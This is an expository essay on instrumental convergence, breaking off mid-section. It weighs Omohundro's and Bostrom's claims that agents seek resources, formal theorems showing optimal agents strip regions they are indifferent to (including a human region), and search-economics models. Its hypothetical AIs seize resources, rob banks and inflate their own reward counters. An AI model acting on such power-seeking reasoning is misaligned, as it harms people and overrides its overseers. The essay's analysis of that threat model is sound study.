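# Why more resources help a reward-maximising agent find better solutions

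## What the claim says and where it comes from

An agent, meaning a system that chooses its actions in pursuit of some goal, can usually achieve that goal better with more resources, such as equipment, raw materials, energy and computing power. Writers on artificial intelligence make this claim about nearly any goal, including goals with no obvious connection to wealth or machinery. Their standard example is a chess-playing robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2013) supposes that the robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. That goal doesn't include getting money or computers, but the robot needs computers to run its algorithms and could spend money on chess books and tutors. Omohundro concludes that the robot could also pursue its goal by breaking into other people's computers and robbing banks, because nothing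 in the goal counts against doing harm.

The claim is that, for almost any non-trivial, open-ended reward function, an agent with more resources can reach or find a higher-scoring solution than the best it could manage with fewer.

### The parts of the claim

The argument depends on which actions a system can choose between, not on what the system is made of. In the talk that introduced the argument, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) counts any system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it runs on neural networks, theorem provers or something else. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects that algorithms for specific optimisation problems have no meaning outside the search space their designers laid down. This seems right for an ordinary chess program, which can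 choose among legal moves but cannot choose to buy a second computer. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, has options beyond the board. The ordinary program would still play better on a faster computer, so the objection counts against the idea that such a program will seek resources, but not against the idea that resources would help it.

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or state, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible. Economists call this a utility function, as does much of the literature on this subject. When the agent cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it maximises expected reward, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. For example, a plan with a 60 per cent chance of a reward of 10 and a 40 per cent chance of no reward has an expected reward of 6.

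A resource is anything the agent can use or consume to act or compute. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which the resources an agent holds determine which actions it can take. Resources in this model can include machines and techniques as well as matter and energy, because a technique also makes new actions possible.

Money has only instrumental value to the chess robot, which means it is valuable as a means to something else, in this case winning games. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, a resource has positive value to an agent if the best strategy the agent could hope to use includes an action that it can take only with that resource.

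Let V(r) be the highest expected reward that an agent with resources r can obtain, and let r′ be a larger amount of resources. In a weak version of the claim, V(r′) is at least as high as V(r). In the stronger version, V(r′) is higher than V(r), at least if r′ is large enough. For example, a factory might gain nothing from an extra bolt but a good deal from an extra lathe. The adjectives "non-trivial" and "open-ended" are meant to rule out cases where the weak version holds and the strong one fails.

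A reward function is trivial if it gives the same score to every outcome the agent can affect. If every outcome scores 7, for example, V(r) is 7 whatever resources r the agent has. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, says that a system with such a function has in effect no final goals and hardly counts as an agent. A nontrivial function can still ignore very large parts of the world. The chess robot's reward does not depend on copper mines, but the robot could use their copper to build computers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an agent indifferent to a region when its reward does not depend on the state of that region, so anything it does there is purely instrumental.

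An objective is open-ended if its score could still go up at any level of resources the agent is likely to reach. It is satiable if the highest score takes only a limited amount of resources. "Win this game of noughts and crosses" is satiable. The board has nine squares, so a complete guide to good play is small, and once the agent has the guide, more computers don't raise its score. "Win as many games of noughts and crosses as you can" is open-ended, since more boards allow more games. The distinction is less clear than these examples suggest, because even an agent with an apparently finished task could spend spare resources on checking its work, as the philosopher Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will*.

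If an objective counts as "open-ended" only when extra resources could still raise its score, then extra resources help with open-ended objectives by definition. Tarsney quotes a similar complaint from another philosopher, Gallow, who points out that one can define "power" so that its usefulness becomes a tautology. The complaint is fair, but a definition doesn't settle how many objectives are open-ended, or whether the same few resources would raise the score on all of them.

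### Reaching a better outcome and finding one

Resources can raise an agent's score by making better outcomes possible. The pure case is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that Tarsney credits to Bostrom's 2003 work. The machine's reward is the number of paperclips in the world. With another tonne of steel wire, it can make another tonne of paperclips by the method it already uses.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, imagined a machine with a different kind of shortage. Its task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares report the story, which they take from Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, the machine might consume the Earth in order to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently. (The attribution is not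 entirely firm. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a short entry on the scenario, says only that it "possibly" originates with Minsky.)

If a proof exists and is short enough to print, the machine could have printed it on its first day with the equipment it had. It uses the supercomputers to find out which symbols to print. These extra resources go into searching for a plan, whereas the paperclip machine's wire goes into carrying one out.

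A hard task with a definite end can behave like an open-ended one until it is finished. Proving a theorem is satiable, like noughts and crosses, in that more computers don't help once the proof is found. But until then, each extra stretch of searching adds to the chance of finding one, and if the problem is hard enough, this may continue past any amount of computing the machine could collect.

More resources can help with most objectives in both ways. A paperclip maximiser could use spare computing power to search for a design that needs less wire. The chess robot could use a faster processor to find stronger moves and a second robot body to play two opponents at once.

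"Better" here means higher by the agent's own reward, which need not be what the designers wanted or what anyone would want. In the same talk, Omohundro considers a chess robot whose reward is the number in an internal register that counts its wins. The best solution by that reward is to increase the number directly instead of playing chess, and a robot with more memory could store a bigger number. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include calculating the decimals of pi and counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and more resources would improve the sand count too.

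### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The paperclip and Riemann stories each concern a single goal. Omohundro turned the idea into a general argument about goals. His paper on self-improving systems (Omohundro, 2007) lists resource acquisition as one of four "drives" that such systems would show, along with efficiency, self-preservation and creativity. The better-known version, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), appeared in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. It defines a drive as a tendency "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". When Omohundro presented the paper in Memphis that March, he named four basic resources: space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy available to do work. He said that for almost all goals, having more of these resources lets a system pursue the goal more effectively.

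Bostrom stated the idea in its most general form in 2012. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Resource acquisition is one of the five categories he discusses, along with self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement and better technology. He thought that with mature technology, basic resources such as matter and energy could serve almost any goal.

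Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like the ones people feel. He observed that most adults have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The argument about the chess robot requires only that the robot compare plans by the number of wins it expects from them. Plans that involve more money sometimes have more expected wins, even if the robot doesn't crave money.

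### Three claims that are easy to run together

Omohundro's 2013 essay says that "better outcomes can usually be achieved as more resources become available", and concludes that a rational system will develop subgoals of getting resources. Bostrom's thesis draws the same inference with the word "implying". This inference skips two steps where the argument could fail. Even if more resources would help an agent, acquiring them may not be worth what the agent gives up to get them, and even if it is, real agents may not seek them.

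The claim that more resources would help compares two situations that differ only in how much the agent has, leaving aside how it got the extra. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of ways AI might lead to catastrophe, adding options cannot lower the best value an agent can attain, provided that the old options remain available, keep their values and require no more to carry out than before. The paper adds that acquiring resources in practice takes time, may change the environment and may provoke a response from others, and that an honest evaluation has to include all of these.

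A resource can help an agent and still not be worth acquiring, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the chess robot wins 100 games a year, and a new computer would raise this to 110. If the robot received the computer as a gift, it would be better off however long it had left to play. But suppose it must earn the money, and would miss out on 25 wins while working. If it then has two years left to play after the purchase, it gains 20 wins and ends up 5 behind. If it has ten years, it gains 100 and ends up 75 ahead. The robot should buy the computer only in the second case, even though the computer adds 10 wins a year in both. Bostrom accepts the general point that agents without easy ways of acquiring resources, or of turning them into something useful, may often find that the investment is not worthwhile.

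An agent may not seek resources even when they would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would make an agent's goals more likely to come about, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad thinks the step from the first to the second is much harder than it looks. Money would help him with many of his own goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's robot lacks these other concerns, but only because Omohundro gave it a single goal. Much of the disagreement between Thorstad and Omohundro is about how closely real systems will resemble that robot.

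Agents can also seek resources that don't help them. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. In environments where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

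## How resources widen the range of outcomes an agent can reach

Let B be an agent's budget of resources, and let F(B) be its feasible set, meaning every plan it could carry out with that budget. If R(x) is the expected reward of a plan x, the best the agent can do is

V(B) = the maximum of R(x) over all plans x in F(B).

If the budget grows from B to B′ and the agent can still carry out all its old plans, V(B′) is at least as high as V(B), because the agent can always use the plan that used to be best. This proves the weak version of the claim for any reward, whether the agent is rewarded for paperclips, chess wins or grains of sand.

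For example, suppose an agent with three units of energy has three possible plans, which score 2, 4 and 5, so V(3) is 5. A fourth unit of energy makes one more plan possible. If the new plan scores 1, the agent ignores it and V(4) is still 5. If it scores 6, V(4) is 6.

### Free disposal

The proof assumes only that the old plans remain possible. Economists usually justify this by assuming free disposal, which means that an agent can leave a resource unused at no cost. For example, an agent with four tonnes of wire can carry out any plan that takes three, as long as it can leave the fourth unused.

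An agent can't always discard extra resources for free. Large power stations are expensive to stop and restart, so when demand for electricity drops, their operators sometimes pay customers to take the surplus. The owner of a worn-out car may have to pay somebody to tow it away. In these cases, getting rid of the extra unit costs money, so V can fall. Money and computing power are closer to the ideal case, since a spare computer can sit switched off, although it still takes up space.

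Economists call their version of V the indirect utility function. Levin and Milgrom (2004), in *Consumer Theory*, define it as the most utility a consumer can get with wealth w at prices p. Her feasible set is her budget set, which contains every bundle of goods she can afford. This set grows when her wealth rises or prices fall, so neither change can leave her worse off. If her wealth and all prices double, the set doesn't change. Similarly, a more efficient motor can widen an artificial agent's feasible set as much as extra fuel would, and a bigger bank balance doesn't widen it if all prices rise in proportion.

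### When the best score goes up

V rises strictly only if some new plan scores higher than every old one. A larger budget can open up many plans without adding one that does. Suppose an agent wants to build as many bicycles as possible, and it has 10 frames and 20 wheels. Another 10 wheels would let it do many new things with wheels, but it couldn't build an eleventh bicycle without another frame. With 5 more frames as well, it could build 15 bicycles.

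In consumer theory, more wealth never lowers the highest utility a consumer can attain, whatever her preferences, according to Wolitzky's *Lectures 3—4*, slides for a 2015 course at MIT. Every increase in wealth raises that utility if all prices are positive and her preferences are "locally non-satiated", a standard condition which means that, whatever bundle she has, she would prefer some other bundle very close to it.

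Levin and Milgrom give a short proof. If her wealth rises from w to w′ and she buys the best bundle she could afford at w, she has money left over, so she could also afford any bundle close enough to it. By local non-satiation, one of those nearby bundles is better. Her best bundle at w′ is therefore better than her best bundle at w.

Local non-satiation fails for an agent that has already reached the highest score its objective allows, and it can also fail when goods are sold only in whole units. Levin and Milgrom suggest handling goods such as cars by letting utility depend only on the whole number of cars. If cars are all the consumer cares about, having half the price of a car doesn't raise her utility, so V rises in steps as her wealth grows. Similarly, the next unit of budget might not raise the score of an agent with an open-ended objective, even though some larger budget would.

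### Marginal value

The marginal value of a resource is how much V rises when the agent gets one more unit. It is the slope of the graph of V against B.

Wolitzky explains the slope by asking what a consumer should do with an extra dollar. The consumer should spend it on whatever gives the most "bang for the buck". Suppose a paperclip maker buys wire at 2 dollars a kilogram, and each extra kilogram lets it make 1,000 more paperclips. An extra dollar buys half a kilogram, so the marginal value of a dollar is 500 paperclips. If the maker could get 800 paperclips by spending the dollar on a better cutting tool, it should buy the tool instead, and the marginal value would be 800.

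Economists also call this number the shadow price of the constraint, and it is zero for a constraint that doesn't limit the agent. The bicycle builder with 10 frames and 30 wheels would gain nothing from another wheel but could build one more bicycle with another frame.

V can keep rising forever as the budget B grows, even if each extra unit adds less. If V(B) = 100B/(B + 1), the first unit brings the score to 50, the second to about 67 and the third to 75. The score is 90 with 9 units and 99 with 99 units. More units always help this agent, but the last 90 add 9 points in total, while the first adds 50. An agent can therefore have an open-ended objective and still gain little from a larger budget.

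Diminishing returns like these are common but not inevitable. *Chapter 7. Concave Programming* shows that a firm turning inputs into revenue has a positive but diminishing marginal product when its problem is concave. Roughly, a problem is concave if the agent can always split its resources between two plans and do at least as well as the average of the two. Launching a rocket does not meet this condition. If reaching orbit takes 100 tonnes of fuel, the first 99 tonnes may add nothing until the agent has the last one.

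The slope also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the slope ten times as steep without changing any of the agent's choices. Levin and Milgrom give a more extreme example in a footnote. As long as no risk is involved, replacing a utility function u with (u − c)³, where c is any constant, doesn't change how the consumer ranks bundles. But where her best attainable utility equals c, the slope of the new function is zero, even though more wealth would still get her something she prefers. We can therefore compare V(B) with V(B′) for one agent, but we learn very little from comparing the slopes of two agents with different goals.

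### A universe made of regions

So far we have assumed that the agent is given its extra resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask when an agent's best plan would include taking them, in particular from a part of the world it doesn't care about. Their model uses the same maximisation as before, but describes how each plan unfolds over time.

The universe in the model consists of a fixed number of regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent picks an action for each region, and that action and the region's present state determine its next state. The agent also has a pool of resources. Before it acts, it allocates some of them to each region and may hold others back. The actions it can take in a region depend on what it has allocated there. The model can represent space travel by giving the agent no effective actions in a distant region until it has obtained and spent the resources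 needed to get there.

Actions can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent's pool for the next step is what it held back plus whatever comes back from the regions. Regions affect each other only through the pool. A strategy is a complete list of actions and allocations that ends with the agent halting in every region. It is feasible if the agent has the resources it allocates at every step.

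Each region's utility depends on its state when the agent halts, and the agent's total utility is the sum across regions. The agent carries out whichever feasible strategy gives the highest total.

The set-up allows free disposal, because any resource the agent doesn't allocate to a region stays in the pool. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can therefore write that resources "can only lead to more freedom of action".

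### Cheap lunches

A null action gives the agent no resources beyond those it put in. Doing nothing to a forest is a null action, and so is painting the trees blue. A non-null action produces at least one new resource, such as timber.

A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region where every step returns all the resources it used and at least one step also produces something new. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources.

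Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind actions that return at least the resources they use. Their example is building solar panels, which uses energy at first and later returns more. Their formal definition is stricter and requires every time step to return what it used, so the panels count only if one step is long enough to both build them and recover the energy.

A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy for the rest of the universe if it requires no resources that the strategy uses elsewhere. A free lunch requires no resources at all, so it is compatible with every strategy.

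### From "some optimal plan" to "every optimal plan"

Suppose an agent's strategy takes nothing from a certain region, and a compatible cheap lunch is available there. According to Lemma 1, the agent can add the cheap lunch to its strategy and everything else will still be feasible. The old actions in the region never added to the agent's pool of resources, and the new ones never shrink it, so at every step the agent has at least the resources it had before. It can therefore follow its original plan in all the other regions. If it is also indifferent to what happens in the region with the cheap lunch, its total utility stays the same.

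It follows (Theorem 1) that if some optimal strategy has a compatible cheap lunch in a region the agent is indifferent to, then there is an optimal strategy that takes a non-null action in that region. If the lunch is free, we can conclude this without knowing what the agent wants in other regions.

This result is weak because it concerns a tie between optimal plans. An agent that is indifferent to a forest might have one optimal plan that fells trees and another that leaves the forest alone, and Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect the agent to choose the first. The authors claim only that felling may be very hard to rule out.

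Theorem 2 breaks the tie. Let u be the best total the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from this one. The theorem has three conditions, besides indifference to the region:

- Some plan for the other regions would score more than u if the agent had certain extra resources at certain times.
- A cheap lunch in this region would supply those resources in time, over and above what the lunch itself uses.
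- The lunch is compatible with the plan.

If these conditions hold, every optimal strategy takes at least one non-null action in the region. A strategy that takes nothing from the region scores at most u from the other regions, while combining the plan with the lunch scores more than u from them. The region itself contributes the same amount either way, because the agent is indifferent to it.

The weak version of the claim is that some optimal plan takes the resources, and the strong version is that every optimal plan does. Lemma 1 requires only that the old plans remain possible. Theorem 2 also requires that a new plan beats all of them, which is the strictness condition for V.

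Felling one tree would satisfy the theorem's conclusion, and the agent needn't take the particular lunch it mentions, since there may be a better one in the same region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares introduce their paper as an argument that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources", but Theorem 2 by itself doesn't establish that agents will seize all of them.

The theorem is also about optimal strategies. It predicts behaviour only because the model's agent, by definition, carries out an optimal strategy. What Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit is therefore an assumption of the model.

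Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the result plausible but not especially new. He illustrates it with coffee beans, whose welfare he cares little about and which he grinds to powder every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves say that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. I think the theorems are useful mainly because they list the conditions for the conclusion, so someone who doubts it can say which condition fails.

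### An agent that cares somewhat

Theorem 3 drops the requirement that the agent be completely indifferent to the region's state. Let d be the difference in the agent's utility between the region's best state and its worst. If the plan that uses the region's resources scores more than u + d in the other regions, every optimal strategy still takes something from this region, because the gain elsewhere outweighs the worst damage the agent could do here.

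Suppose u is 10 and d is 4, with the region worth 4 in its best state and 0 in its worst. If the agent leaves the region alone, its total score is at most 14. If taking the region's resources would raise the score elsewhere to 15, the agent does better by taking them, even if doing so ruins the region completely.

If the score elsewhere would rise only to 13, the theorem doesn't apply, but the agent may still take the resources. For example, if taking them would lower the region's value from 4 to 2, the total would be 15, which still beats 14. So the theorem gives a sufficient condition for taking resources, and an agent that doesn't meet it may still harm the region.

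Benson-Tilsen and Soares think Theorem 3 partly confirms Omohundro's thesis. If some actions in the real world produce more resources than they consume, and those resources make other useful actions possible, most agents will have a strong incentive to take the actions that produce them.

### The Bit Universe

A toy world called the Bit Universe illustrates the theorems. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is either ordered (0 or 1) or disordered (X). At each time step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also flip one bit in each region between 0 and 1, which uses one unit of energy. When the agent halts, it scores each region by multiplying the number of 1s by the region's weight. Burning takes no energy, so the agent can burn ordered bits in a region with zero weight to gain energy without lowering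 its score.

The following example uses these rules with invented figures. Region A has a weight of 1 and holds 000, and Region H has a weight of 0 and holds 101. The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent could use only region A, its best score would be 1. It would burn the first bit, leaving X00 and one unit of energy, then use that energy to set the second bit, leaving X10. It couldn't score higher, because each new 1 takes a unit of energy and each unit of energy uses up a bit, so three bits are enough for only one such exchange.

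When the agent can also use region H, the best score is 3. The agent burns all three bits in H, which leaves XXX, and uses the three units of energy to turn A into 111. Here u is 1 and the plan that uses H scores 3, so the conditions of Theorem 2 hold. Every optimal strategy burns all of H, because a score of 3 requires three flips and leaves no bits in A to burn, so all the energy has to come from H.

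Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove something similar for regions of any size m. Suppose the agent is indifferent to H but not to any other region, and the other regions start with at least m zeros in total. Then every optimal strategy burns all, or all but one, of the bits in H.

To see why, suppose a strategy leaves two bits in H unburned. If a 0 remains outside H, the agent could burn one of the two bits and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0s remain outside H, the agent must have burned at least one bit there, because H has supplied at most m − 2 units of energy and there were at least m zeros to deal with. It could have burned one of the two spare bits in H instead, and used the energy from the other to make sure that the bit it saved is a 1. Either way, the strategy wasn't optimal.

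This comes much closer to "all available resources", but it depends on the agent having a use for them. Suppose the illustration had another ignored region, G, which also held three ordered bits. The agent could then reach its highest possible score of 3 by burning either G or H and leaving the other alone. Theorem 1 still applies to H, but Theorem 2 doesn't, because the agent can score 3 without H.

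The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that having much more energy elsewhere would not be enough to protect humanity. They argue that an agent indifferent to humans would strip the human region too, unless doing so used more resources than it gained. They add that each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day.

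The reply works if the agent's objective is open-ended enough that it can still use the Earth's energy after collecting the rest. In the illustration with G, the agent has no reason to burn H, even though doing so requires no resources and yields three units of energy. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both authors worked, puts the claim more carefully. It says that agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided that the usefulness of the resources outweighs what it takes to extract them.

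### Giving the region some weight

The illustration can also show what happens when the agent cares about H. Suppose H now holds 111, the state the agent likes best, and A still holds 000 with a weight of 1. The table gives the agent's total score for three strategies at three weights on H.

| Weight on H | Take nothing from H | Burn one bit in H and one in A | Burn all of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.75 | **2.5** | **3** |
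| 0.8 | 3.4 | **3.6** | 3 |
| 2 | **7** | 6 | 3 |

Bold marks each strategy that beats taking nothing. If neither of the other strategies does, taking nothing is in bold. At a weight of 0.25, the condition of Theorem 3 holds, since 3 is more than 1 + 0.75, and the agent strips H completely. At a weight of 0.8, the condition fails, but the agent's best strategy is still to take one bit. At a weight of 2, the agent takes nothing from H.

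Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that the agent in their toy world interferes with the human region, H, whatever the agent values. The bottom row of the table is a limited exception, because H was already as the agent wanted it. If H had started as 010, an agent that gave H a weight of 2 would have burned two bits in A to change H to 111, against the wishes of anyone living there who preferred 010. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect this kind of conflict to be the usual case, on the grounds that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

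Thorstad objects that these claims about human preferences go well beyond the theorems. He also points out that somebody, presumably the agent's designers, has to choose the weights and could be expected to give the human region a large one. The agent would then move resources into that region from less favoured ones, as it does when H starts as 010. The theorems can't settle this disagreement, because they take the agent's utility function as given.

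### An agent that needs no time to think

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is unrealistic in important ways. It always finds the best feasible strategy, which is far too hard to compute in any realistic environment. They write that assuming an agent can do this amounts to assuming it is more or less omniscient. Levin and Milgrom warn of the same feature in consumer theory, where perfect information is "built deeply into the formulation" of the consumer's problem.

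The paper suggests that its result still has some bearing on real systems. It argues that if a perfect maximiser would find some way to strip a region, a powerful system that approximates one would very likely do the same if it could work out how. But the paper accepts that the model can't show when a particular limited agent would start to behave like this.

The model also counts only the final state, so the agent loses nothing by taking a thousand steps to gather resources first. Thorstad's restatement of the model instead adds up utility over every time step, so the agent would lose utility by taking a long detour.

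The agent also isn't made of anything in the regions of its world, so nothing it does there can damage or improve its mind. The authors suggest some partial remedies. The model could represent the agent's death as a state of the world after which none of its actions has any effect. It could represent computing power by letting the agent act only once every hundred turns until it acquires certain resources, and more often after that. The authors call these solutions "somewhat ad hoc", and the extra computing power would only let the agent act more often, not choose a better strategy, because its choice of strategy was already perfect.

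In this model, Minsky's theorem-proving machine would have no use for supercomputers because it would already know which symbols to print. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a model of limited agents might reveal incentives that theirs cannot, including incentives to acquire computing power and information about logical truths that are hard to compute.

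## How resources help an agent find better solutions

The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model always knows its best plan, but an agent that designs bridges or drugs has to search for one and can examine only some of the possibilities before it chooses. Its score depends on the best plan it finds, which may be much worse than the best plan in its feasible set. Extra resources can therefore raise its score by letting it examine more plans, even if those resources add no new plans to the feasible set.

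### The best of n tries

In the simplest model of search, the agent tries n candidate solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is an independent random draw from the same distribution, and the agent can tell which candidate is best. One more try can't lower the best score found, because the agent can ignore the new candidate. How much another try raises the best score depends on the distribution.

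Suppose each of n scores is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The scores divide the interval into n + 1 gaps, which are equal on average, and only one gap lies above the highest score. The expected highest score is therefore n/(n + 1).

Now suppose that most candidates are poor, a few are good and there is no ceiling. In the exponential distribution with an average of 1, the chance that a score exceeds x is e^(−x). To find the expected best, imagine switching on n light bulbs whose lifetimes follow this distribution. A bulb that still works has the same prospects as a new one, so the first failure comes after 1/n on average, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on. The last bulb therefore fails, on average, at

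1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n.

This is about 2.9 for 10 tries and 5.2 for 100. After that, each tenfold increase in tries adds about 2.3.

A Pareto distribution has more very high scores. With an exponent of 2, the chance that a score exceeds x is 1/x², for any x of at least 1. On average, one try in n exceeds √n, because the chance of exceeding √n is 1/n. The expected best score in n tries grows at the same rate and is about 1.77√n.

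| Tries | Uniform scores | Exponential scores | Pareto scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 5.2 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 7.5 | 56.1 |

Going from 10 tries to 1,000 raises the expected best score by about 10 per cent if the scores are uniformly distributed. It multiplies the expected best score by 2.6 if they are exponential, and by almost 10 if they are Pareto. The benefit of a hundredfold increase in budget therefore depends on how far the best solutions score above the rest, and there is no benefit if all the candidates score the same.

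The spread of rewards depends on the reward function as well as on the candidates. Suppose the profits from possible inventions follow the Pareto distribution above, and that one agent's reward is profit while another's is the logarithm of profit. Both would choose the same invention from any list, but the logarithms follow an exponential distribution with an average of one half, so the second agent has less to gain from a long list. If each agent can either take 10 tries for certain or gamble on getting 1,000, and losing the gamble means getting the least profitable invention possible, the first agent should gamble if its chance of winning is above about 8.5 per cent, and the second if its chance is above about 39 per cent.

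Economists use the same model to study invention. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) treats new ideas as combinations of existing ones and gives each combination a random value. Earlier work by Samuel Kortum suggested that steady economic growth required these values to follow a Pareto distribution. Jones shows that distributions with fewer extreme values, such as the exponential, are enough if the number of draws grows as fast as the number of possible combinations.

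If the scores of combinations are exponentially distributed, the best of the 1,023 combinations that ten ingredients can form has an expected score of 7.5. Twenty ingredients can form about a million combinations, with an expected best of 14.4. Each new ingredient roughly doubles the number of combinations and adds about 0.7 to the expected best. But an agent with twenty ingredients that can try only 1,000 combinations still has an expected best of 7.5. It must try more combinations to benefit from the extra ingredients.

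All these figures assume that the tries are independent. Trying a thousand bridge designs that differ only in paint colour helps little more than trying one.

### Problems with a pass mark

Some solutions either work or don't. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each try independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 99.3 per cent chance in 500. The extra 400 tries add only 36 percentage points.

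Returns diminish much later on a harder problem. If p is one in a million, 100 tries give a 0.01 per cent chance of success and 10,000 tries give almost 1 per cent, so a hundred times the budget makes success about a hundred times as likely. The chance that Minsky's theorem-proving machine succeeds might keep growing almost in proportion to its budget for a very long time. If p is zero, as it would be if no proof exists, a larger budget does not help.

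To benefit from more attempts, the agent must also be able to recognise a success. A locksmith trying a hundred keys can tell when one turns the lock, but an agent that produces a hundred medical diagnoses, one of them correct, has gained little if it can't tell which one is correct.

### When to stop searching

So far, the agent has tried options for free. If it has to pay for each try, it must decide when the best option it has found is good enough to stop. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves this problem for a character called Pandora, who faces several closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward, and she pays a fee to open it. She can stop whenever she likes and keep the largest reward she has found.

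Suppose all the boxes are alike and open without delay. Pandora should find the number z for which the cost of one more try equals the expected gain above z. If c is the cost of a try and X is the score it will produce, then

c = the expected value of (X − z), counting it as zero when X is below z.

She should search until her best find exceeds z, because another try gains her more on average than it costs only while her best find is below z.

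A reward-maximising agent holds out for a better solution when each try takes less away from its reward. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent's best score so far is z. Another try beats z with probability 1 − z, and by (1 − z)/2 on average when it does, so the expected gain is (1 − z)²/2. The agent should keep searching until this gain falls to the reward it loses per try, which happens at z = 0.8 if it loses 0.02 and at z = 0.9 if it loses 0.005.

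Weitzman points out that z is also what Pandora can expect to end up with, after costs, if she has an endless supply of identical boxes. If each box costs 0.02 to open, she needs five tries on average to find a score above 0.8. That score will average 0.9 and her tries will cost 0.1 on average, which leaves 0.8.

The same rule gives these figures for the three distributions:

| Scores | Cost of a try | z | Average number of tries | Average total cost |
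|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Uniform | 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | 0.02 | 3.9 | 50 | 1 |
| Exponential | 0.005 | 5.3 | 200 | 1 |
| Pareto | 0.02 | 50 | 2,500 | 50 |
| Pareto | 0.005 | 200 | 40,000 | 200 |

When each try takes a quarter of the resources it did before, the agent makes more tries and finds a better result for all three score distributions. But the total resources it uses on search halve if the scores are uniform, stay the same if they are exponential and quadruple if they are Pareto. So a more efficient computer might lead an agent to use either less electricity or more.

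An agent with a small budget may have to stop before it reaches z. With uniform scores and a cost of 0.02 a try, an agent that can pay for at most three tries can expect 0.70 after costs, and one that can pay for ten can expect 0.79. Unlimited tries would raise this only to 0.80, so the second agent would gain very little from money for more tries and would gain more from cheaper tries.

In the pass-or-fail case, Weitzman's formula is z = R − c/p, where R is the reward for success, c is the cost of a try and p is its chance of success. Since a success takes 1/p tries on average, its expected cost is c/p. If R is 100 and p is one in a thousand, a try that costs 1 isn't worth making, because a success would cost 1,000 on average. If the cost of a try falls to 0.05, a success costs 50 on average and the search is worthwhile. Better equipment that lowers the cost of a try can therefore lead an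 agent to attempt problems that it was previously right to leave alone.

### Long shots first

In Weitzman's main result, the boxes differ, and each has its own z, which depends only on that box's contents, cost and delay. Pandora should open the boxes in descending order of z and stop when her best find exceeds the z of every box still closed.

This can lead to a surprising order. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop two technologies for making a product more cheaply, but it will use only one of them. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and takes two periods. It has a 20 per cent chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. The interest rate is 10 per cent per period.

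The department should develop omega first, even though alpha looks better in every usual respect. On its own, alpha is worth 55.5 after costs and interest, compared with 19.7 for omega. But starting with omega gives an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha, because the department never has to pay for alpha if omega succeeds and can still develop alpha if omega fails. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains a similar example in terms of the information that the riskier box gives the searcher about what to do next.

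A box's z doesn't depend on how bad its poor outcomes are, because Pandora can discard them. More spread among the good outcomes raises z. The benefit of a long shot therefore depends on having the money to try something else if it fails, so a department with money for only one project should develop alpha.

Weitzman acknowledges that the model leaves out several things, including parallel searches, deadlines, risk aversion and tries that reveal something about other candidates. The rule is no longer guaranteed to be best when these are added. Several of the omissions matter for an artificial agent, which might run a thousand tries at once on a thousand computers and use the results to choose the next thousand.

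### Equipment that produces information

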